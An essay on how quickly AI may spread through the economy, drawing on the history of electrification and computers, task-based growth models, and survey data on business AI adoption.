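Unit drive was in use before 1900, and engineers understood its advantages soon after. Yet electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machines in 1899 and 25% in 1909, according to Devine. David and Wright put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Homes adopted electricity more slowly. About 3% had electric lighting at the turn of the century, according to Pethokoukis's 2023 newsletter essay *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The share was 78.7% by the 1940 census.

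Productivity growth picked up even later. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

Paul David attributed the delay to owners having no good reason to scrap factories that still worked. Suppose a fully electric plant costs $1 million and saves $50,000 a year. An owner whose steam plant still works well earns 5% a year on the switch and will probably wait. An owner who needs a new plant anyway, and would otherwise pay $950,000 for the old design, gets the same yearly savings for an extra $50,000 and will switch at once. The pace then depends on how quickly old factories wear out and how many new ones companies build. Architects and engineers also had to learn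 how to design the new kind of factory for each industry.

Between 1899 and 1909, factories generated the electricity for 60 to 70% of their motor capacity themselves, but power from utilities became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917. Around the same time, the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes. If they are right, the forty-year delay wasn't inherent to the electric motor, and a different immigration policy might have changed it by years.

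Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, gives more weight to engineering than David does. In urban transit, printing and paper making, long delays reflected how hard it was to apply motors to the work, and electrification generally went quickly once somebody had solved that problem. The disagreement matters a lot for AI because, on Goldfarb's account, most of the delay is the time until models can do a given kind of work, which test scores can track, while on David's, much of the delay starts after the technology works. Goldfarb may be right about how motors got into factories, and David about how long owners took to rebuild factories around them.

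Economists also disagree about how much electricity contributed to productivity. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified in the early 1900s raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. But Ristuccia and Solomou, who compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, doubt that electricity brought a general productivity bonus. Gains at individual factories do not guarantee a productivity surge in every country that electrifies.

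### Computers and Solow's remark

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, when Intel invented its first microprocessor. In the summer of 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth then weakened. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that output per hour in American business grew only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, about 2.25 percentage points slower than from 1950 to 1972. Growth picked up after 1997 and was back to about 2% a year by the start of 2000.

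Economists who later broke this rise down by industry mostly credited the makers of computers and chips first, and then heavy users such as wholesalers, retailers and financial firms. AI has begun similarly, since the companies that make it are also among its heaviest users.

One explanation for the long wait is that computers were a small part of the economy's equipment, so even very fast growth in computing could not add much to overall growth. David cites an estimate by the economist Daniel Sichel that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives a similar explanation for steam, whose gains came only after 1830 because steam-powered industries were at first a small fraction of the British economy.

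Computers also spread less evenly than motors had. By 1975, computer equipment and software made up more than 5% of the capital in six of 62 American industries, while others made no serious use of them until after 1985. Overall, computers spread more slowly than electricity did, even though their price fell at least 100 times as fast. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may have slowed adoption, since a company that expects next year's computer to be much better and cheaper may do well to wait. AI models are improving and getting cheaper even faster, so some companies may put off rebuilding their work around a model they expect to replace within months.

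### Why productivity can dip before it rises

A new technology needs investment that official statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and training. As a result, measured productivity often dips before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company's 100 employees each handle 10 orders a year. For three years, 10 of them stop handling orders to redesign the work around new software. The company now handles 900 orders a year with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. Statisticians count the lost orders but not the new procedures. When the 10 employees return, the new procedures let everyone handle 12 orders a year, and measured productivity rises by a third, from 9 orders per employee to 12. The improvement over the original 10 is only a fifth, and part of that is the return on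 three years of unrecorded investment. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterward.

*The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) describes research that divides this process into an investment phase and a harvesting phase, with a longer wait when the technology is more transformative. David adds that companies waste money on dead ends and that statisticians struggle to value new products.

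Electrification shows something like the dip. Companies often added motors to their existing equipment, so for years they paid for two systems. Devine's index of manufacturing output per unit of capital fell from 100 in 1879 to 48.9 in 1919, then recovered to 74.5 in 1929. But it had already fallen to 69.9 by 1899, when motors provided less than 5% of drive capacity, so most of that early fall must have had other causes.

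The J-curve makes it hard to test AI with productivity statistics. You would expect productivity to stay flat for a few years if companies were reorganizing around the technology, but also if it were a disappointment.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

The best measurements of how long technologies take to spread compare countries. Diego Comin and several co-authors plotted each country's use of a technology over time, such as its number of telephone lines relative to the size of its economy. The curves have a similar shape everywhere, but some start later and some run lower. A later start means a longer adoption lag, which is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country, and a lower curve means less intensive use.

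*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. The lag at the 90th percentile was ten times as long as the lag at the 10th.

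Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that the adoption lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 40 years, and countries that have not adopted a technology at all have no adoption curve to measure.

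Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, the difference in adoption lags between poor and rich countries shrank, but the gap in how heavily they used the technologies widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Fink and colleagues found the same widening for older technologies, but signs that the gap was narrowing for those invented after 2000.

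Most of the world can use a new AI model within days of its release, so the adoption lag is close to zero. People still differ in how intensively they use AI, as with Codex inside and outside OpenAI. Historically, gaps in intensity lasted longest, so shorter adoption lags are weaker evidence of fast diffusion than they seem.

### Could early users have shown which industries would follow?

The industries that relied most on electricity and computers early on tended to rely on them most decades later. Jovanovic and Rousseau ranked 15 manufacturing industries by the share of their power that came from electricity, and the 1889 and 1929 rankings had a correlation of 0.64. For computers, the correlation between the 1961 and 2001 rankings was 0.56 across 62 industries.

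If the industries' shares roughly followed a bell curve, these correlations imply that, for two industries picked at random in 1889, the heavier user of electricity had about a 73% chance of still being ahead in 1929. For computers, the equivalent chance over forty years was about 70%.

The reasons for the early lead were less useful for predicting which industries would adopt motors quickly later. Clothing, textiles and printing took up motors first because they needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control. Printing and publishing alone had over a quarter of all motor capacity in 1889. But the industries that switched most rapidly after 1899 included rubber, primary metals, machinery, and stone, clay and glass, and most of the fast switchers had been heavy users of steam. Steelmakers and printers wanted motors for largely different reasons. The same may be true of AI, which probably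 took over coding first partly because computers can easily check code, while a bank or a hospital may adopt it for quite different reasons.

The order in which industries and countries adopt new technologies seems to partly reflect lasting features of the adopters. Electricity spread through Japan's industries in much the same order as through America's, according to David and Wright. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries ranked very similarly in their adoption of different technologies. If the same is true of industries, a forecaster could learn a good deal about how AI will spread from which industries adopted computers early, without looking at coding.

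The productivity gains from electricity, by contrast, reached most industries at about the same time. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups in the same decade, so there was almost no order to predict, and early users had little advantage. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise together, and the gains of the 1970s and 1980s to mushrooms, which pop up here and there.

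These industries all used motors for the same purpose, to turn machines. Going from textiles to rubber is a much smaller step than from writing code to negotiating a contract or treating a patient, so the 73% figure is probably too generous for AI.

### Could early users have shown when?

Economists have long described the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't) grow by a constant factor each year. In 1889, electric motors made up about 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower in American factories, or 0.26%. By 1899 their share was just under 5%, so the odds had grown about twentyfold. At that rate, motors would have reached half of all factory power by about 1909.

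The actual share in 1909 was 25%, and it took about another ten years to reach half. A careful forecaster using the standard method would have been about ten years too early and would still have had no idea when productivity would rise.

| | Electric motors in US factories | Computers and software in US industries |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 1% in the median industry | 1894 | 1971 |
| Productivity growth picked up | After 1919 | After 1997 |
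| Correlation of industry rankings 40 years apart | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Evenness of the spread | Nearly all industries at about the same time | Some before 1975, others after 1985 |

The dates in the table suggest a regular lag. Productivity growth picked up 25 years after electricity reached 1% of power in the median industry, and 26 years after computers reached the same point. Applying the electricity lag to computers would have predicted the second pickup to within a year.

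But Jovanovic and Rousseau chose the 1% rule in 2005, when they knew what had happened with both technologies. With only two cases and a free choice of starting date, a match can occur by luck. Other starting points work much less well. Electricity's surge came 37 years after the first central power station opened in 1882. Counting 37 years from 1952, when a mainframe predicted the result of the US presidential election, gives 1989, in the middle of the slump.

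Wars and policy also affected how quickly electricity spread. Japanese manufacturing productivity grew 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920 and 4.3% a year in the 1920s, while American growth rose from 0.2% to 5.3%. David and Wright think the First World War may have held back American factory building, leaving a backlog that companies cleared in the 1920s. Such a delay could not have been predicted from printers' use of motors in 1889.

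The historical lags give very different dates for AI. A 25-year lag from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would end in 2047. If that lag has shrunk in proportion to Fink and colleagues' adoption lags, which fell from 50 years to 15, it would be about seven and a half years and end in 2030. The second estimate is very rough, because those adoption lags are between countries, not between invention and productivity.

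### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

The right precedent also depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three earlier ones. The light bulb made workplaces safer and better lit, so productivity grew faster while businesses installed bulbs. Once everyone had them, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to new products and factory layouts and kept improving, so its effect on growth lasted much longer. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding things with it.

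Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, which they consider encouraging for productivity. In a 2026 version of the argument, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, they call the evidence "suggestive". They note that companies adopted AI quickly for coding, but that regulation, skill shortages and high costs often hindered its adoption for other uses.

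If automated coding only makes software cheaper to produce, it resembles the light bulb, and its effect on growth will fade once every software team has it. It resembles the dynamo if other companies use cheap software and agents to reorganize their work, and the microscope if it speeds up AI research.

The long delays described above apply only to the dynamo comparison. A research tool can have a large effect with only a few hundred users, because everyone else benefits from the discoveries without changing how they work. The history of electrification is therefore good evidence about how fast insurers and hospitals will adopt AI, but much weaker evidence about whether a few AI companies can automate their own research, since those companies have already reorganized around the technology.

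### Could AI spread faster?

Several things that delayed electricity do not apply to AI. Companies don't have to tear down a working factory to use a model. They can rent AI from existing data centers, whereas early electric factories often had to generate their own power. Later adopters can also avoid early adopters' mistakes. Britain's factories electrified faster than America's after the First World War and had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of borrowing a mature technology.

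AI may also be able to do some of the reorganizing. Electrification had to wait for a generation of experienced factory architects and engineers. A coding agent can already write the software that connects two old databases, and a model can interview staff about how they do their jobs and draft new procedures.

Computers weaken the case for this optimism, because they did not require companies to rebuild factories either. Offices could install them quickly, but the productivity gains still took decades. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* explains that economists mostly trace differences in adoption to the costs of "co-invention", the work each company has to do to fit a general technology to its own business. Those costs vary a lot among companies, and this work may be harder than buying the equipment.

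Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption can go only as fast as people, organizations and institutions change. They expect this to take decades, and longer where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical records company, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital. Companies find such problems only by using a product on real work, which takes time however capable the model is.

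The two sides disagree most about how much of an organization's adjustment AI can do by itself. If an insurer wants AI agents to settle claims, AI can greatly speed up linking the systems and writing new procedures. It helps less with persuading a regulator or getting managers to give up some authority. If either of those takes three years, doing the rest in a week saves little time.

The large gap in Codex use supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But it comes from the first year or so of capable agents, and very fast diffusion would also show a gap in its first year. The gap would be much stronger evidence if it were still as wide in 2028.

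New companies could get around slow organizations. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never used steam, and small electric motors let them go straight from hand looms to power looms. By 1930 Japan's shift to electric power was more complete than America's. Similarly, an insurance startup that designs its work around AI agents has no old procedures to replace. It still needs a license, but it could take customers from established insurers without waiting for them to change.

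## What do economic models say cheap software does for the rest of the economy?

Free and unlimited software would make the United States only about 2% richer, according to a model by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In the model, cheap software matters much more if it helps companies automate other work or speeds up research, but nobody has measured those effects well. Estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade range from under 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

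In other models, which link tasks more closely, AI can improve for a long time with little effect on how a company works, and then take over a whole series of tasks at once.

### An economy made of tasks

Economists usually model automation by dividing production into tasks. A restaurant buys food, cooks it, serves it and cleans up, and for each task the owner uses a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Joseph Zeira proposed a model of this kind in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) models machines that compete with high-skilled workers, such as programmers, as well as low-skilled ones.

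Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes two opposing effects. When a machine takes over a task, costs fall and companies can produce more, but the people who did that task lose work. The size of the gain depends on how much of the economy the task makes up and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

### Why free software adds about 2%

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is below 1, so every task is necessary and the scarce ones, which they call "weak links", hold back the rest. In their model, if software became unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), where s is software's share of GDP. The same formula gives the ceiling for unlimited coding within AI research, but coding may be 40% of an AI researcher's work, while software is about 2% of GDP.

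| σ | GDP gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The well-known estimate of a 2% gain is based on a σ of 0.5. In March 2026 Jones and Tonetti lowered their preferred value to 0.3, which reduces the estimated gain to less than 1%.

The 2% share comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks or hospitals. Counting those programmers would probably not change the result much, because the country's software engineering jobs pay roughly $230 billion a year, less than 1% of a $30 trillion economy. The assumption that the people who used to make software stay idle matters more. If they and their equipment moved to other work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%.

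The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because prices dropped faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other things, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Similarly, if AI makes software much cheaper and software's share of GDP rises, the weak-link model is probably wrong about software.

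### How automation raises growth

Jones and Tonetti also find that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But most of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) came from using machines for more tasks. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have disappeared, or at least 57% with σ at only 0.1.

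Making software cheaper improves a task that companies have already automated, or soon will, so most of the benefit depends on what they do with the software. A better claims system adds little for an insurer if people still decide every claim, and much more if it lets the insurer automate those decisions. Forecasters should therefore look at how companies use the software.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research produces better machines, which make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In the January 2026 version, income per person is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than if growth stayed constant.

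That version opens with a warning that the numbers are likely to change, and they have since changed. Jones and Tonetti added a second case in March, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Jones presented newer figures in May.

| Version | Extra income by 2040 and 2060 if AI continues the historical pattern | Yearly growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
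|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% and 19% | Not included |
| March 2026 | 3% and 13% | Nearly 10% |
| May 2026 | 4% and 15% | 13% |

The results for the historical pattern are fairly stable, but those for the faster case depend heavily on the version of the model. Even the stable results rest on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each was automated in different years. They call this the "weak link" in their results. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate were twice the true rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

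Whether growth eventually accelerates without limit also depends on the automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. By the March paper's approximate formula, the threshold is about 1.75% a year. ChatGPT estimated the historical rate at 1.7%. An error much smaller than the method's likely uncertainty could therefore completely change the long-run forecast, although it would hardly affect the forecast for 2040.

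Productivity gains in research raise income more than gains in software do. The January paper also simulates a single 25% increase in research productivity, which leaves income after 20 years 22% above the old trend, compared with 4% in the software case. If automated coding made researchers in general that much more productive, this would matter far more than the direct effect of cheap software. But the increase would have to reach research in every field, and METR's finding that progress had doubled at Anthropic covers only one company's work on AI.

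### Objections to slow growth

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the January model contains little that is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas a real company held back by one slow task would direct its research at that task. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey also doubts that the relationship between research spending and new ideas will stay as it was over the past 40 years if AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose experiments.

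These are reasonable objections, and the one about directing research at bottlenecks is probably the most damaging, because cheap programmers make it easier to work on whatever task is holding a company back. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input beside people and machines, but this would change less than it seems to. In the model, a digital worker is just another kind of machine, and it speeds up growth only if it can do the tasks that are still scarce. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

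The blog Bayesian Investor instead disputes the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti list work likely to need people for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, because it expects general-purpose robots around then. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter. The blog therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

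The Bayesian Investor blog correctly notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But its main evidence for a break from the historical trend is METR's time horizons, which it extends from software to physical work such as nursing. That is a very large extrapolation, since models are still much weaker at operating a computer by sight than at coding.

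### How much productivity in the next decade?

Jones and Tonetti contrast two other estimates for the next ten years. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would add less than 1% to productivity, and Aghion and Bunel's would add about 7%.

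Small differences in the inputs can produce a gap this wide. In a task model, the gain over a decade is roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects multiplied by the saving on those costs. If AI takes over tasks worth 5% of costs and does them 15% more cheaply, the gain is 0.75%, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. If it takes over tasks worth 28% of costs and does them 25% more cheaply, the gain is 7%. Evidence about coding can help estimate the saving, because companies can see how much less a finished feature costs, but it is much less useful for estimating what share of all work AI will affect.

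Jones and Tonetti's 4% by 2040 works out at about 0.2 percentage points a year, but it isn't directly comparable because it measures only how much growth accelerates. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers, and AI may be one of the inventions needed to keep that up. This is one of two scenarios in Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. AI could therefore contribute a lot to growth without raising the growth rate.

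Some people who work on AI expect far more. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discusses growth of 10% a year by 2035 and predicts that economists will call the figure insanely high and AI researchers will call it insanely low.

GDP also misses some benefits. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones's work shows modest growth effects for perhaps a couple of decades. The article adds that AI might speed up medical research. A cancer cure could be worth much more to people than it adds to GDP.

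Harm may come sooner than growth. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones attributes this to weak links, since automating one link adds little but breaking one can do great damage. A model that is superhuman at software engineering could help an attacker hack the financial system long before it made the country much richer.

### When each task depends on the others

In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks need one another, but a company can decide about each separately. Many jobs don't work that way. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer's 1993 version multiplies the qualities of all the parts to get the quality of the product,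 so one bad part can ruin it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Suppose there are four tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the others, which makes the product of their qualities about 2.4 times as large. The company gains even if the machine does its task slightly less than half as well as the worker did. The worker may also earn more, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

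The order of tasks can matter as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps, such as finding data, analyzing it and writing a report. If AI does one step, a person has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), the person checks only the last one, and AI starts the chain again if the result is wrong.

One of their examples has three steps, with times that can be read as minutes:

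| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's result | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company judges each step separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, it succeeds on about a quarter of its attempts, and each attempt takes four minutes to check, so the total falls to 15.6 minutes. The company gives AI the second step even though AI usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would take longer than letting AI try again.

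Better AI then saves time in jumps. In another example, the job has only the second and third steps, and AI's success rate on both improves. While AI succeeds at the easier step less than half the time, people do everything, which takes 14 minutes. As that rate rises from 50% to about 92%, AI does only the easier step, and the total falls to 10.3 minutes. Above 92%, AI does both steps, and the total falls to 4 minutes as AI becomes perfect. The last eight or so points save 6.3 minutes, compared with 3.7 minutes for the previous 42 or so.

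The example assumes that a person can recognize a bad result by checking only the last step. That is often reasonable for software, because a test can reveal a mistake made much earlier. But a lawyer may have to repeat the research behind a finished opinion to check it. Chains should therefore be longer in coding than in most office work, and success with long coding tasks is weaker evidence about other jobs than it seems.

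Demirer and colleagues also tested the model on data about which tasks people give to AI. AI does neighboring steps together far more often than expected by chance, and people are more likely to use it for a step if they also use it for the steps before and after it. For some of the data, a language model had to put an occupation's tasks in order, but the results were similar for processes that practitioners had documented. These correlations from an early stage of adoption fit the theory but don't prove that chains caused the pattern.

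### What a count of automated tasks misses

Many forecasts add up the tasks that AI can do or already does. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August is one such measure. In the models above, this kind of count can mislead for several reasons.

The share of tasks done by machines can rise a long way without economic growth changing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Income kept growing at about the same rate over that period, so the rising share was not a leading indicator of faster growth.

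Two jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI can also benefit differently. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the suitable steps alternate with the others, the company uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the suitable steps are consecutive, AI does both and the job takes about 24 minutes. A forecaster therefore needs to know the order of the steps too.

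Larger firms have more reason to adopt AI because they can spread the fixed cost of adapting it to a task over more work. *AI and Scale* (2026) models this for computer vision and projects that by 2035 automation will reach 23% of firms, which will have 60% of employment. A survey that counted companies would therefore show much slower adoption than one that counted workers.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, adding up the tasks exposed to AI overstates how many people will lose their work. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from Dario Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If that remaining tenth takes as long as before, each worker can produce ten times as much, and employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much. That seems more plausible for software than for tax returns.

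A better indicator would measure how many steps in a row AI completes between human checks, and what people do with the time they save. The time horizon is closer to this than a count of tasks is, though it is based on tasks that computers can check.

### Would research come before other work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, dispute the usual prediction that AI will automate coding, then research, then everything else. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development, and about half of the growth to more capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor, so automating ordinary work would be worth much more than automating research.

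They also doubt that AI could automate research first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks on the official list for medical scientists needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved tasks like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and managing long projects. An AI system that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, so they expect automation to reach a large part of the workforce before it fully takes over research.

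The argument is much stronger for medicine than for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Critics give other reasons AI research could be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Failure also matters less in research, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon or an accountant has to be right nearly every time. AI research is also lightly regulated and familiar to AI developers, two things that also helped automate coding.

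Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research wouldn't achieve much by itself, because compute for experiments would limit it. They point out that decades of better programming tools brought only marginal gains in research. But they wrote that before the coding agents of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research considerably while most other work has changed little. That estimate is for AI helping researchers, so it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's claim about replacing them.

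They could also be right that most of the economic benefit will come from automating ordinary work, but wrong about what gets automated first. AI companies might automate their own research before the resulting models do ordinary work. Governments may care more about the order, because a country that automated research on AI, chips or weapons could gain power long before its GDP rose much.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an argument that even very capable AI would leave most jobs to people because automating them isn't worth the trouble. If computing power stays scarce, companies will use it first where it earns the most, which would favor AI research over retail work even if a model could do both.

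## Is other work following software engineering?

Other industries are well behind software in adopting AI, and the effect on their jobs has been small so far. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. At the recent rate of growth, the overall share would reach 60% in about three years, though it may never get that high. The number of American software engineers was still growing in mid-2026, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Economists have also measured modest job losses in marketing, graphic design and customer service.

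### What counts as using AI?

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Each business answers about every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the latest results 25.0% said yes, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which summarizes a Goldman Sachs report. The question doesn't measure how much a business uses AI, so a yes can mean that one clerk drafted a letter with a chatbot or that AI agents settled half of an insurer's claims.

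AI use varies a lot by industry. The figure above 60% is for computing and publishing firms, a group that includes companies that sell software. In May, when the overall figure was 19.8%, the rate was 39.7% in the broader Information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that agriculture, transportation and construction lag behind and that manufacturing is in the lower half. Ranking industries by how many of their employees work at a computer would give roughly the same order, so the ranking is weak evidence that other industries are following software in particular.

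Health care is a partial exception. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Licensing has evidently not kept doctors' offices from using AI, although writing up a visit is very different from treating a patient. Nursing homes and other residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

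Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms had 32% of employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), then strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Two-thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. A typical business seems to start with marketing rather than coding, which came first at the frontier companies.

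Other studies differ in whom they cover and what they measure. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, who may use a chatbot without their employer counting it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, using data from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are probably not typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. For *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey asked companies whether AI had any effect on their operating profit.

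| Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| US employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees | Use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Businesses in the St. Louis Fed's data | Paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Actively use AI | 69% |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey | Report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

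The McKinsey share was flat, even though use was rising in the Census data. Similarly, nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of them used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The frontier companies' agents now work more hours than their staff do, so you would expect a gap of this kind in the effects.

### How long until other industries reach 60%?

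An S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which the odds of adoption grow by a constant factor each year, gives a rough estimate of how long adoption takes to climb from 25% to 60%. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5, so their natural logarithm rises by about 1.5. If the logarithm rises by r each year, the climb takes about 1.5/r years, which is three years if r is 0.5 and a year and a half if r is 1.0.

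In the Census series, r is about 0.5. Kent Applied's table of the two-weekly results shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in a little under eleven months, a rate of 0.50 a year. Before November 2025, the bureau asked a narrower question, about AI in "producing goods or services". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share saying yes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. It had reached about 10%, which implies a rate of about 0.56. On these figures, the average American business would reach the current level of computing and publishing firms in late 2029.

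Growth hasn't always been this fast. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the older series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, which corresponds to r rising from about 0.3 to about 0.6. At the earlier rate, the same climb would take five years, and at the later rate, two and a half. Nobody knows whether better agents will raise the rate again.

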